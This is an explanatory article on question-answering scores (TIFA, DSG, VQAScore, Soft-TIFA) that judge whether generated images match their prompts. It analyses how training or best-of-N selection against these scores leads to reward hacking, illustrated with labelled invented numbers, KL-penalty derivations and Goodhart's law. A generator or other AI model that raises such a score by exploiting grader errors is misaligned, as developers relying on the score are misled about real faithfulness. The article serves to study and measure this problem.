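# Gaming question-answering based faithfulness scores for generated images

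## How question-answering faithfulness scores work

A text-to-image generator makes a picture from a written prompt. Faithfulness is how closely the picture matches what the prompt describes, regardless of how beautiful or realistic it looks. For the prompt "two dogs", a clumsy drawing of two dogs is more faithful than a sharp photograph of one dog.

People can judge faithfulness by looking, but a developer who compares several models on thousands of prompts will rarely pay for that, so researchers have built automatic graders. A grader is the whole procedure that turns a prompt and an image into a score. Many graders now work by question answering. Software turns the prompt into one or more questions, such as "Are there two dogs?" A vision-language model, which takes an image and text as input and replies in text, then answers them from the image. The score measures how well the answers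 fit the prompt.

Developers also train generators on these scores. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, describe an example from Arena, which runs a public leaderboard for image generators. A language model broke 10,000 training prompts into 182,000 yes/no questions. A vision-language model answered the questions for each new image, and the fraction of positive answers became one part of the reward the generator was trained to increase. A grader's mistake does more harm in training than on a leaderboard, because training can steer the generator toward images that trigger it.

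### Why similarity scores gave way to questions

The usual automatic measure before question answering was CLIPScore. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, designed it for the reverse problem of judging whether a caption fits a photograph. It relies on CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. One network turns the image into a vector (512 numbers, in the version they used) and the other turns the text into a vector of the same length. Neither network has access to the other's input. Training pushed the vectors of matching pairs to point the same way and the vectors of mismatched pairs to point apart, so the angle between them serves as a measure of fit:

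CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

Here c is the text vector and v is the image vector. The factor of 2.5 only stretches the scale, since the cosines Hessel and colleagues observed ranged from about 0 to about 0.4.

CLIPScore is fast and takes little compute, but its values are hard to interpret. Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Davidsonian Scene Graph* that a CLIPScore of 0.3 is low for a realistic image but high for pixel art, and the score doesn't show which part of the prompt the image got wrong.

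A more serious problem is that CLIP handles sentence structure badly. Winoground, a test designed to expose this, pairs two images with two captions that contain the same words in a different order. Lin, Pathak and colleagues report in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* that CLIPScore got all the pairings in an example right 7.8 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent for random guessing and 85.5 percent for people. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) reports that CLIP was 56 percent accurate on spatial relations, roughly chance level, and *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) lists counting and negation as other known weaknesses.

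CLIP's training explains much of this. *VQAScore* (Lin, 2024) points out that the wrong captions for an image during training usually describe an unrelated scene, so recognizing the main objects is enough to pick the right one. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) compares any scoring function with a version of it that ignores which attribute belongs to which object. The simpler version's training loss is higher by at most (π + π′) × log 2, plus an exponentially small term. Here π is how often training shows a caption with the attributes swapped, and π′ is how often a random wrong caption happens to use the same object and attribute words. Both rates are close to zero in web data, so training gives CLIP almost no reward for telling a red car beside a blue dog from a blue car beside a red dog.

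Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, measured a related effect in CLIP's text vectors by changing one thing in captions of up to five sentences. The old and new vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.943 when a color changed and were almost identical, at 0.992, when a spatial relation changed. The comparison is a little unfair because a color change could affect several sentences, while a relation change affected only one. But the gap remained when they cut each caption down to the edited sentence. CLIP's vector then kept 98 percent of the information about color that a plain word count carries, but only 52 percent of the information about the relation. A grader built on such vectors will have trouble detecting spatial errors, such as a cat on the wrong side of a chair.

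Developers had also tried having a captioning model describe the image and then comparing the description with the prompt. Hu, Liu and colleagues pointed out in *TIFA* (2023) that a captioning model may leave out what the prompt asked for and produce "a field of grass with trees in the background". Developers tried object detectors too, which can check objects, counts, colors and positions, but not weather, materials or activities. Question answering became the preferred method mainly because questions can be about anything.

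### TIFA

Hu and colleagues based TIFA (Text-to-Image Faithfulness evaluation with question Answering) on a method from research on text summaries, in which a program checks whether a summary supports the same answers to questions as the full text. TIFA applies this check to a prompt and an image.

A language model (GPT-3 in the original version) writes the questions in a single pass, using 15 hand-made examples as a guide. It lists the elements of the prompt, assigns each to one of 12 categories such as color, counting or spatial relation, and writes two questions per element. For "three" in "A photo of three dogs", the questions are "are there three dogs?" (yes or no) and "how many dogs are there?" (1, 2, 3 or 4).

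A second language model, UnifiedQA, then answers every question from the prompt alone. TIFA keeps a question only if UnifiedQA picks the same choice as GPT-3 and gives a closely matching answer in its own words. This filter removes questions that can't be answered from the prompt. People checked 1,000 of the remaining question-answer pairs and judged 7 unreasonable.

Finally a vision-language model answers the surviving questions from the image. The score is the share of its answers that match the expected ones:

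TIFA = (number of answers that match) / N

where N is the number of questions. In the formal definition the model picks the most probable of the listed choices. Most of the models that Hu and colleagues tried had no training in multiple choice, so in practice the software lets the model answer freely and then takes the choice with the most similar wording.

The published benchmark has 4,081 prompts with an average of 6.3 questions each, so one wrong answer typically lowers an image's score by about 16 points out of 100. All questions count equally, even if the prompt's writer cares more about some than others, and an element with two questions left after filtering counts twice as much as an element with one.

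An atom is a checkable part of a prompt (an object, an attribute, a count or a relation). A decomposed score combines the answers to separate questions about a prompt's atoms. Most later decomposed scores follow TIFA's design.

### Davidsonian Scene Graph

Cho and colleagues found faults in the questions that earlier systems generated. Some questions combined two facts, so a "no" to "is there a blue motorcycle?" could mean either that the motorcycle is missing or that its color is wrong. Others were duplicates, such as "what type of vehicle is this?" asked alongside "is there a motorcycle?". In a manual check of 30 prompts, 78.5 percent of TIFA's questions dealt with a single fact and 65.4 percent were free of duplication. Cho and colleagues also found contradictory answers, where a vision-language model would answer that an image has no motorcycle and then, to the next question, that the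 motorcycle is blue.

Their replacement is Davidsonian Scene Graph, or DSG, named after the philosopher Donald Davidson's account of how sentences break down into elementary statements. A language model first lists the elementary statements in the prompt, such as that there is a motorcycle, that the motorcycle is blue, and that the motorcycle is next to a door. It then rewrites each statement as a yes/no question whose expected answer is "yes", which causes trouble when a prompt says what should be absent. Finally, it records which questions depend on others. "Is the motorcycle blue?" depends on "is there a motorcycle?", and a question about a relation depends on the questions about both objects it connects. On the same 30 prompts, 96.5 percent of DSG's questions dealt with a single fact and 97.5 percent were unique.

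The scoring uses these dependencies. Let yᵢ be 1 if the model answers "yes" to question i and 0 otherwise. The mark for the question is

sᵢ = yᵢ × (the product of sⱼ over all questions j on which i depends)

and the score is the average of the marks, (s₁ + … + s_N) / N. A "no" to the motorcycle thus turns every question about the motorcycle into a "no", whatever the vision-language model answered. Cho and colleagues also tried leaving the dependent questions out of the average, and tried ignoring the dependencies. Counting them as "no" agreed best with people's answers to the individual questions, though the choice hardly changed how the overall score tracked human ratings.

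### VQAScore

Lin and colleagues went the other way and gave up decomposition. They argue that language models break complex prompts into bad questions. For the prompt "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", DSG produced "is the someone happy?" and "is there another person?". VQAScore puts the entire prompt into one question, which makes it a whole-prompt score:

VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '{prompt}'? Please answer yes or no.")

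The P stands for a probability inside the vision-language model. The model writes text by assigning a probability to every word that could come next, and the software normally picks a word and discards the probabilities. VQAScore keeps the probability of "Yes" and uses it as the score. This is a soft score, unlike the right-or-wrong marks of TIFA and DSG, so it can separate two images that would both get a "yes", one at 0.95 and the other at 0.60. Lin notes that asking a model to write out a grade from 0 to 100 works less well, because it tends to give most images similar grades, such as 90.

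Unlike CLIPScore, this approach processes the image and the question together before the vision-language model answers, so the model can use the structure of the sentence, including word order, when it interprets the picture. Lin and colleagues trained their own model, CLIP-FlanT5, to strengthen this ability. In CLIP-FlanT5, the question can influence the internal representation of the image, while in many popular models only the image can influence the representation of the question.

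VQAScore loses information about which part of the prompt the image got wrong. A score of 0.40 does not show whether the error was in the color, the count or the position. The weighting of the prompt's parts also happens inside the model, where nobody can inspect it.

### Soft-TIFA

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, combined separate questions with soft scores. Their benchmark has 800 prompts, which a program assembled from templates. Each prompt contains 3 to 10 atoms, where an atom is an object, attribute, number or relation. Words like "a" and "and" don't count, so "three pink pigs" has three atoms and "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. Templates also produce the questions, so every atom gets exactly one. TIFA doesn't guarantee this, because it uses a language model to write the questions, and the model can miss something in a long prompt.

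For each question the grader records pᵢ, the probability that the vision-language model gives to the expected answer. Soft-TIFA then comes in two versions, one with the arithmetic mean and one with the geometric mean:

Soft-TIFA (arithmetic) = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

Soft-TIFA (geometric) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

The arithmetic version estimates how many atoms a generator gets right. The geometric version is meant to track whether the whole prompt came out right, since one very low probability sharply lowers the product. Accuracy on atoms and on whole prompts can differ widely. When people marked the images atom by atom, the best generator in the study, Qwen-Image with expanded prompts, got 85.3 percent of the atoms right but got every atom right for only 35.8 percent of the prompts.

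### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The prompt is "two black cats to the left of a red chair", which has six atoms. The image instead shows two black cats to the right of a red chair.

| Question | Probability of "yes" | Right-or-wrong mark |
|---|---|---|
| Are there cats? | 0.98 | 1 |
| Are there two cats? | 0.95 | 1 |
| Are the cats black? | 0.97 | 1 |
| Is there a chair? | 0.99 | 1 |
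| Is the chair red? | 0.96 | 1 |
| Are the cats to the left of the chair? | 0.20 | 0 |

The share of answers marked correct is 5/6, or 0.83. DSG gives the same score because both objects exist, so the dependencies between questions don't affect it. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 5.05/6, or 0.84. Their geometric mean, the sixth root of their product (0.17), is 0.75. All four scores are fairly high for an image that a person would call wrong.

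The vision-language model answered all six questions correctly here, so the high score comes entirely from averaging. If the model instead misjudged the position and gave the last question 0.80, the share of correct marks would rise to 1.00 and both means would rise to 0.94. Both cases are false acceptances, meaning high scores for an image that does not match its prompt, but a more accurate vision-language model would prevent only the second.

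The geometric mean helps most when the model is very confident that the image contains an error. If the last question scored 0.01 instead of 0.20, the arithmetic mean would fall only to 0.81, while the geometric mean would fall to 0.45. The DSG rule helps when the model answers "yes" to questions about a missing object. If the image had two black cats and no chair, the model might still answer "yes" to the questions about the chair's color and the cats' position. A plain count would again give 5/6, but DSG would cancel both answers and give 3/6.

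VQAScore yields a single probability for the whole sentence instead of doing this arithmetic. That probability could be 0.2 or 0.9, depending on how much weight the model happens to give to "to the left of".

The scores can still be useful for comparing images. A picture with the cats on the correct side, and 0.95 on the last question, would score 0.97 under both means, higher than the faulty one. Problems start when someone uses the score as a target.

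### What counts as gaming

A reward is a score that training or selection tries to raise. Reward hacking happens when the reward goes up but the thing it was supposed to measure does not. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, were the first to define it formally, as optimizing an imperfect stand-in for the true goal and getting poor results on the true goal. They also showed that almost every imperfect stand-in can be hacked if the system is free to adopt any behavior. Under the stricter definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), hacking occurs only if the optimized system does worse on the true goal than the system it started from. In its example, a traffic simulation rewards average speed, and the self-driving cars learn to block the on-ramps, which keeps the highway fast but leaves everyone on the ramps at a standstill.

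Gaming one of the graders above means raising its score by exploiting its errors while faithfulness stays the same or falls. This definition is broader than the one in *Correlated Proxies* because it includes cases where faithfulness stays the same. If a generator's score rises from 0.70 to 0.90 but its images follow their prompts no better than before, anyone who relies on the score has been misled.

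Research on image generators often uses "reward hacking" to describe poor images that score well. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term mainly for unrealistic or low-quality images that still earn high rewards, and *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) uses it for rising scores on images that people judge to be worse. Such damage is real, but an image can become uglier and more faithful to its prompt at the same time. Garish colors after training on a faithfulness score are a flaw that the score doesn't measure, so they don't show that the generator raised its score without following the prompt more closely.

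Demonstrating gaming takes more evidence than demonstrating that a grader is flawed. A comparison with human ratings can reveal that a score disagrees with people, and an altered image that scores high without matching its prompt proves that someone can fool the grader. Neither finding shows that a generator drifts toward such images under optimization. Testing that requires measuring faithfulness before and after optimization by some other means, either with human judges or with a grader that played no part in the training or selection.

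### Three ways to optimize against a score

A developer can rewrite the prompt, choose among finished images, or change the generator's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behavior.

Rewriting prompts is common and often harmless. Kamath and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o expand each prompt into a description of up to 110 words for the generator, while the grader still compared the image with the original prompt. People then judged more images correct, and for Qwen-Image the share of fully correct prompts rose from 26.8 to 35.8 percent. Rewriting becomes optimization against the score when a program tries many wordings and keeps the one that scores highest.

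Choosing among images is even simpler. The generator makes several pictures for one prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Lin describes this for DALL-E 3, using VQAScore to pick from as few as three candidates. Neither rewriting nor choosing requires access to the model's internals, so both work on commercial systems. But choosing can only return a picture that the generator would have made anyway. Changing the weights removes that limit, because over thousands of training steps, images that the original model almost never produced can become its normal output.

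### How generators make images and learn from a reward

Most of the generators in question are diffusion models or a close variant. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, summarize how diffusion works. In training, software adds random noise to real images little by little, and a neural network learns to undo the process. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each step, with the prompt as a guide, until a clean picture remains. Flow matching, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, call the dominant choice in recent models, blends image and noise along a straight line:

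xₜ = (1 − t) × x₀ + t × x₁

where x₀ is the image, x₁ is the noise and t runs from 0 to 1. The network learns the direction from one end to the other, and generation follows that direction back from noise to image. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the model that they worked with, takes 40 steps by default.

This first round of training teaches a model to imitate captioned images. It contains no check on whether a new picture has the right number of cats. Reinforcement learning can add one. The model tries things, receives a reward for the outcome, and adjusts its weights so that well-rewarded behavior becomes more likely. Black and colleagues treat each denoising step as a decision. The situation is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image; the decision is the slightly cleaner image that comes next. The reward is zero until the last step, when the grader scores the finished picture.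 The aim is to maximize

J(θ) = the average of r(x₀, c) over prompts c and the images x₀ that the model makes for them

where θ stands for the weights and r for the reward. After each batch, the method raises the probability of every step that led to a well-rewarded image. It needs only the final number from the grader, so TIFA, DSG, VQAScore and Soft-TIFA can all serve as r. Other training methods, which Hong and colleagues survey, also use the reward model's gradients, the information about which small changes to an image would raise its score.

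Flow-GRPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, makes a group of images for each prompt and judges every image against the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Here Rᵢ is the reward of image i, and Aᵢ determines how strongly training pushes the model toward or away from that image. Standard flow matching follows a fixed path once the starting noise is set, so the method adds randomness to each step to produce different images to compare. Aᵢ is relative to the group, so if every image in a group has the cats on the wrong side of the chair, the one with the highest score still gets a positive Aᵢ, whatever raised its score.

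Developers usually restrain this training with a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Training then maximizes the reward minus β times the divergence between the trained generator and the original. The developer sets β, and a large value keeps the generator close to the original. The penalty limits score increases whether they come from better images or from grader errors. Liu and colleagues found that, with a suitable β, training reached the same high reward as it did without the penalty and preserved image quality, but took longer.

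## What the scoring rules imply under optimization

In the worked example, an image with the cats on the wrong side of the chair scored 0.84 even though the vision-language model answered every question correctly. Optimization makes high-scoring images more common, whatever the reason for their scores, and much of its effect is predictable from the scoring formulas alone.

### Where a wrong image can pass

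Some atoms in a prompt have no question. *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (2024) criticizes earlier graders for generating questions that can miss key parts of the prompt or ask about things it never mentioned. DSG does fairly well on coverage. Cho and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare its questions with human lists of the atoms in 160 prompts and found that the questions covered 96 percent of them. Optimization doesn't directly target an atom that has no question. If a prompt asks for a man in a hat and no question mentions the hat, hats should stay about as common as before. But they will disappear if hatless images score better on the other questions, perhaps because the face is easier to see.

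Extra content usually doesn't lower the score, because the questions are about whether the requested things are there. Cho and colleagues give the example of a sign that should read "no dogs". The vision-language model answered "yes", but people answered "no" because they took the question to mean that the sign should say only that. GenEval 2 doesn't treat "a" as an atom, so "a sheep" produces no question about number and an image with four sheep can get full marks. A generator could also cover both directions of a spatial relation. If it draws a red chair on each side of the cats, "yes" is a defensible answer to "Are the cats to the left of the chair?"

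Separate questions can also miss attributes assigned to the wrong object. For "a large black cat and a small white cat", the questions might be whether the cat is large, whether it is black, whether it is small and whether it is white. An image of a large white cat and a small black one gets four "yes" answers, even though the colors are swapped. DSG ties each attribute to an object, which prevents confusion between a cat and a chair but not necessarily between two cats. VQAScore uses the whole sentence in one question, so it depends on the vision-language model to match each attribute to the right cat.

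Averaging then hides the errors that the questions do catch. In a prompt with ten atoms, getting the last atom right adds 0.1 to the share of correct answers, the same as getting the first one right. The geometric mean in Soft-TIFA is stricter, but one wrong atom lowers it less as prompts get longer. With nine answers at 0.99 and one at 0.20, it is still 0.84.

Finally, the vision-language model can be wrong. The best of the three models that Cho and colleagues tested in 2023, PaLI, gave the same answer as people to 84 percent of questions about color, 67 percent about counts and 14 percent about written text. It said "yes" to almost any question about text as long as the image contained some. Three generators averaged 80 to 84 percent when PaLI answered the questions and 59 to 66 percent when people did. Newer models are much better, but the direction of their errors still matters, because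 a generator gains only from mistakes in its favor. Even a perfect model would struggle with some questions. The dog-counting question from Hu and colleagues offers no number above 4, so it has no right answer for a picture of six dogs.

### The ideal result of training with a KL penalty

Take a single prompt. Let p₀(x) be the probability that the original generator makes image x, p(x) the probability after training, and s(x) the score. Training with a KL penalty of strength β tries to maximize

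(average of s(x) under p) − β × KL(p, p₀)

where KL(p, p₀) is the average of log(p(x) / p₀(x)) under p. Now define a new distribution,

p\*(x) = p₀(x) × exp(s(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this definition gives s(x) = β × log(p\*(x) / p₀(x)) + β × log Z. Substituting that into the first formula cancels the p₀ terms and leaves

β × log Z − β × KL(p, p\*)

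Training can't change the first term. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when p equals p\*, so p\* is the best possible result. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) derived this for language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a compact proof. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) state the same formula for diffusion image generators in *GDRO*.

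Ideal training reweights the original distribution by exp(score/β). If image A scores higher than image B by some gap, the odds of A against B grow by a factor of exp(gap/β), regardless of why A scored higher.

In a hypothetical case, 30 percent of the original generator's images for a prompt are correct and score 0.90. Another 1 percent are wrong but score 0.99, perhaps because they show large, plain objects about which the vision-language model gives high-confidence answers. The remaining 69 percent are wrong and score 0.20.

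The best wrong images score 0.09 higher than the correct ones. At β = 0.05, this gap multiplies their odds relative to the correct images by exp(1.8), or about 6, and the low-scoring images almost disappear. The correct images keep a weight of 0.30 and the high-scoring wrong ones have 0.01 × 6 = 0.06, so 0.30/0.36, or 83 percent, of the output is correct. At β = 0.02, the same gap multiplies the odds by exp(4.5), or about 90. The high-scoring wrong images then have a weight of 0.90, so only 0.30/1.20, or 25 percent, of the output is correct.

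| Penalty strength β | Mean score | Correct images |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.42 | 30% |
| 0.50 | 0.66 | 62% |
| 0.13 | 0.90 | 93% |
| 0.05 | 0.92 | 83% |
| 0.02 | 0.97 | 25% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.4% |

As the penalty weakens, the score rises in every row of the table, but faithfulness peaks near β = 0.13. A developer who watched only the score would miss the decline that follows. Between β = 0.05 and β = 0.02, the mean score rises from 0.92 to 0.97 while the number of correct images falls by more than half. At 0.02 the generator is worse than before training, so the case meets even the strict definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*.

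The grader in this example is good by ordinary standards. With a cutoff of 0.5, it would judge 99 percent of the original images correctly, and a randomly chosen correct image would outscore a randomly chosen wrong one 98.6 percent of the time. Kamath and colleagues measured 94.5 percent on the latter statistic for the geometric version of Soft-TIFA, the best grader in their comparison. High agreement with people on ordinary images therefore offers limited protection under optimization, because the outcome depends on which images score highest.

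The wrong images could also start out much rarer than 1 percent. At β = 0.01, the gap of 0.09 multiplies the ratio of wrong to correct images by about 8,100, so an error that appeared in one image in 27,000 would become as common as the correct images. However, an image with zero probability under the original generator keeps zero probability under the formula.

Without any penalty, the optimal generator puts all its probability on the highest-scoring images, and in this example all of those are wrong. Korbak and colleagues call this narrowing distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the scoring were perfect. A generator that always drew the same flawless picture of two cats would have lost its variety without gaming the grader.

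### Picking the best of N images

Selection follows the same pattern. Suppose the developer makes N images and keeps the one with the highest score. The chosen image is correct if the batch contains no wrong image at 0.99 and at least one correct image, which has probability

0.99^N − 0.69^N

| Images per prompt (N) | Mean score of the chosen image | Chosen image correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 30% |
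| 3 | 0.67 | 64% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 88% |
| 30 | 0.92 | 74% |
| 100 | 0.96 | 37% |
| 300 | 0.99 | 5% |

In this example, the best batch size is ten images. Up to ten, adding images mainly raises the chance that at least one is correct. Beyond ten, it mostly raises the chance of drawing one of the rare wrong images that score higher than every correct one. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) reports improvements from ranking 3 to 9 candidates with VQAScore, and this example would also show only gains in that range.

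### Pass/fail scores

If the grader instead reports only pass or fail, with a cutoff of 0.5, the correct images and the high-scoring wrong ones all get 1, and the rest get 0. Reweighting multiplies the weight of every passing image by exp(1/β), so the ratio of correct to wrong among them stays at 30 to 1. As the penalty weakens, the share of correct images rises toward 30/31, or about 97 percent, without ever falling. Picking the best of N approaches the same share as N grows, if the developer breaks ties at random.

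The score still overstates success, because it approaches 1.00 while 3 percent of the images are wrong. If a more lenient grader passed the 30 percent of images that were correct and another 20 percent that were wrong, ideal training would end with a perfect score but only 60 percent correct images. That is twice the original share, so someone who trusted the score would be right that faithfulness had improved but wrong about how much. Faithfulness would fall only if passing images were less often correct than failing ones.

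This protection requires a single mark for the whole image. TIFA and DSG mark each question right or wrong but then average the marks, so good images can again receive different scores. On a prompt with six independent questions, a correct image scores 5/6 if the vision-language model misjudges one answer, while a wrong image that passes every question scores 1. At β = 0.05, that gap multiplies the odds of the wrong image relative to the correct one by 28.

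A single pass/fail mark for each image also makes learning harder. If every image in a group fails, the rewards are identical and don't distinguish better images from worse ones. An averaged score would still be higher for an image with five correct atoms than for one with two.

### Goodhart's law and learned rewards

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart made the general point, while discussing monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) credit Keith Hoskin with the later, better-known version, that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it, and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular.

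Taken literally, the slogan is too strong for the example above, where the score is a useful target for quite some time. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes regressional Goodhart from extremal Goodhart, among other mechanisms. Regressional Goodhart occurs because the measure and the goal don't match perfectly, so choosing a high score partly means choosing errors that happen to raise it. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches unusual cases in which the relation between measure and goal no longer holds.

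Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the regressional kind. If a score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution, then

expected gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

When true quality and scoring error have equal variance, half of any gain in the score is real, so quality rises whenever the score does. Independent noise can explain why the score rises more than quality does, but quality declines only if errors cluster among the highest scores, as they do in the invented case.

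Gao and colleagues did find such a decline in language models. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. The large model's rating of the answers first rose and then fell, a pattern known as overoptimization. For best-of-N selection, the change in the rating followed

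gain = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues settled on this curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the decline was weaker. In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty worked much like stopping early.

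More training data for the reward model also delays the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that in a simplified model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization brings no reliable gain. They tested the dependence on M with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using both best-of-N and the exp(score/β) reweighting derived above, and √log M fitted the peak gains well. By that rule, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the peak gain by only about 40 percent. The rule doesn't apply directly to TIFA or VQAScore, because their vision-language models learn from many kinds of data besides comparisons of generated images.

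Other theoretical work studies extreme optimization. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that its effect on the true goal depends on how often very large errors occur. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization doesn't help the goal and strong when it does harm. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a KL penalty can fail completely if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of huge values falls more slowly than exponentially. A model can then get an arbitrarily high average reward by producing a few vastly overrated outputs, while staying very close to the original model and doing no better on the true goal.

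That extreme can't occur with question-answering scores, because they can't exceed 1. But the reassuring theorems don't apply to them either. Kwa and colleagues prove that quality keeps rising when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, but the errors in a score between 0 and 1 can't be independent of quality. If true faithfulness is 1 for a correct image and 0 for a wrong one, the grader can only underrate correct images and overrate wrong ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case of such dependence in which large errors go together with low quality, and optimizing the measure drives the goal toward its minimum.

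### Where real training departs from the ideal

These calculations for the invented case assume that wrong images outscore correct ones. If the 1 percent had scored 0.89 instead of 0.99, weakening the penalty would have raised faithfulness to 100 percent. Experiments are needed to show whether real graders give wrong images the highest scores.

Real training also only approximates p\*. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing the wrong target distribution from failing to reach the chosen one. When a grader's errors make the target wrong, failing to reach it can help somewhat. Training on small groups of images may never encounter a rare error. With 16 images per group, an error that occurs in 1 percent of images appears in about 15 percent of groups, but one that occurs in one image in 27,000 appears in fewer than one group in a thousand. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He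 and Li, 2026) describes another limit on this kind of training, a cap on how much each update can gain from changing an image's probability.

Two other features of real training could make this worse. The formula handles each prompt separately, but a generator uses the same weights for all of them, so a trick that raises the score on one prompt can spread to others. Flow-GRPO also divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group. In a group with fifteen correct images at 0.90 and one wrong image at 0.99, the wrong image gets an advantage of almost 4, and it would get the same advantage with a score of 0.91.

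That division also changes the effect of β, because dividing the reward by a standard deviation σ shifts the balance between reward and penalty in the same way as multiplying β by σ. In the invented case, σ is about 0.33 at the start and about 0.03 once the low-scoring images are gone and 83 percent of the output is correct. The developer hasn't changed β, but the penalty is now effectively ten times weaker, just when the remaining differences in score favor the wrong images.

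## Studies comparing the scores with human judgments

In the invented case, the outcome of training depended on which images the grader scored highest. The first evidence about real graders comes from validation studies, in which researchers compare a grader's output with people's judgments. Almost every grader comes with such a study, but the studies compare different things. In some, researchers check whether the grader and a person give the same answer to a single question about an image. In others, they check whether people also rate the higher-scoring images higher, or whether the grader ranks image generators in the same order as people do.

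Ranking generators is the easiest of these tasks because errors on single images largely cancel out when scores are averaged over hundreds of images. Training and selection use the scores of single images, so a grader's success at ranking generators is only weak evidence that it will be reliable for either.

### The early studies

The first comparisons used TIFA160, a small test set of 800 images made from 160 prompts by five generators (three early versions of Stable Diffusion, minDALL-E and VQ-Diffusion). Cho and colleagues published human ratings of these images on a scale from 1 to 5. Researchers usually measure agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the automatic scores put the images in the same order as people do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

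*Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (Chen, Ross and colleagues, 2026) compares the older results with new ones on the same images.

| Grader | Vision-language model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | none (CLIP) | 0.28 |
| TIFA | InstructBLIP | 0.46 |
| DSG | PaLI | 0.57 |
| VQAScore | CLIP-FlanT5 | 0.71 |
| Separate questions | Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.66 |
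| VQAScore | Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.75 |

TIFA and DSG clearly beat CLIPScore, as the original studies set out to show. The table doesn't show that DSG's questions are better than TIFA's, since the two used different vision-language models. Chen and colleagues avoided that problem by testing separate questions and VQAScore's single question with each of five models. VQAScore had the higher Spearman correlation for four of them. For the fifth, Molmo-7B-D, separate questions had the higher correlation, 0.59 to 0.54. The images in all these studies are very different from what current generators produce.

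The result also depends on the raters' task, because a grader that averages yes/no answers has an advantage when the human ratings are averages of yes/no answers too. *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* gathered more than 100,000 human ratings of images from four generators, using four rating templates. Depending on the template, raters scored an image on a scale, marked each word of the prompt, answered DSG-style questions, or chose between two images. The study aimed to separate disagreements caused by an ambiguous prompt from those caused by a poor grader. If people can't agree on whether an image fits a vague prompt, a comparison of graders on that prompt mostly measures noise.

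### The audit of GenEval

GenEval, from 2023, is similar to the question-answering graders but checks images with an object detector instead of a vision-language model. It has 553 short prompts, such as "a photo of two backpacks". The detector finds and counts the objects, CLIP determines their colors, and the positions of their bounding boxes are used to determine whether one object is left of or below another. At its release, GenEval's results matched human judgments on 83 percent of images, and on 91 percent of those where all the raters agreed. It became a standard benchmark, and papers often reported gains of 2 or 3 points on it.

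Kamath and colleagues tested whether it still worked. They made one image per prompt with each of eight generators released between 2022 and 2025, and for six of the eight they made a second set from expanded prompts. Three people judged each of the 7,742 images, giving 23,226 annotations. Every rater answered two yes/no questions, one about whether the image matched the prompt and one about whether it was well made. Only the first answer counted, and the second question was included to help raters separate faithfulness from quality. All three raters agreed on 85.1 percent of the images, and the majority decided the rest.

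| Generator (original prompts) | GenEval score | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

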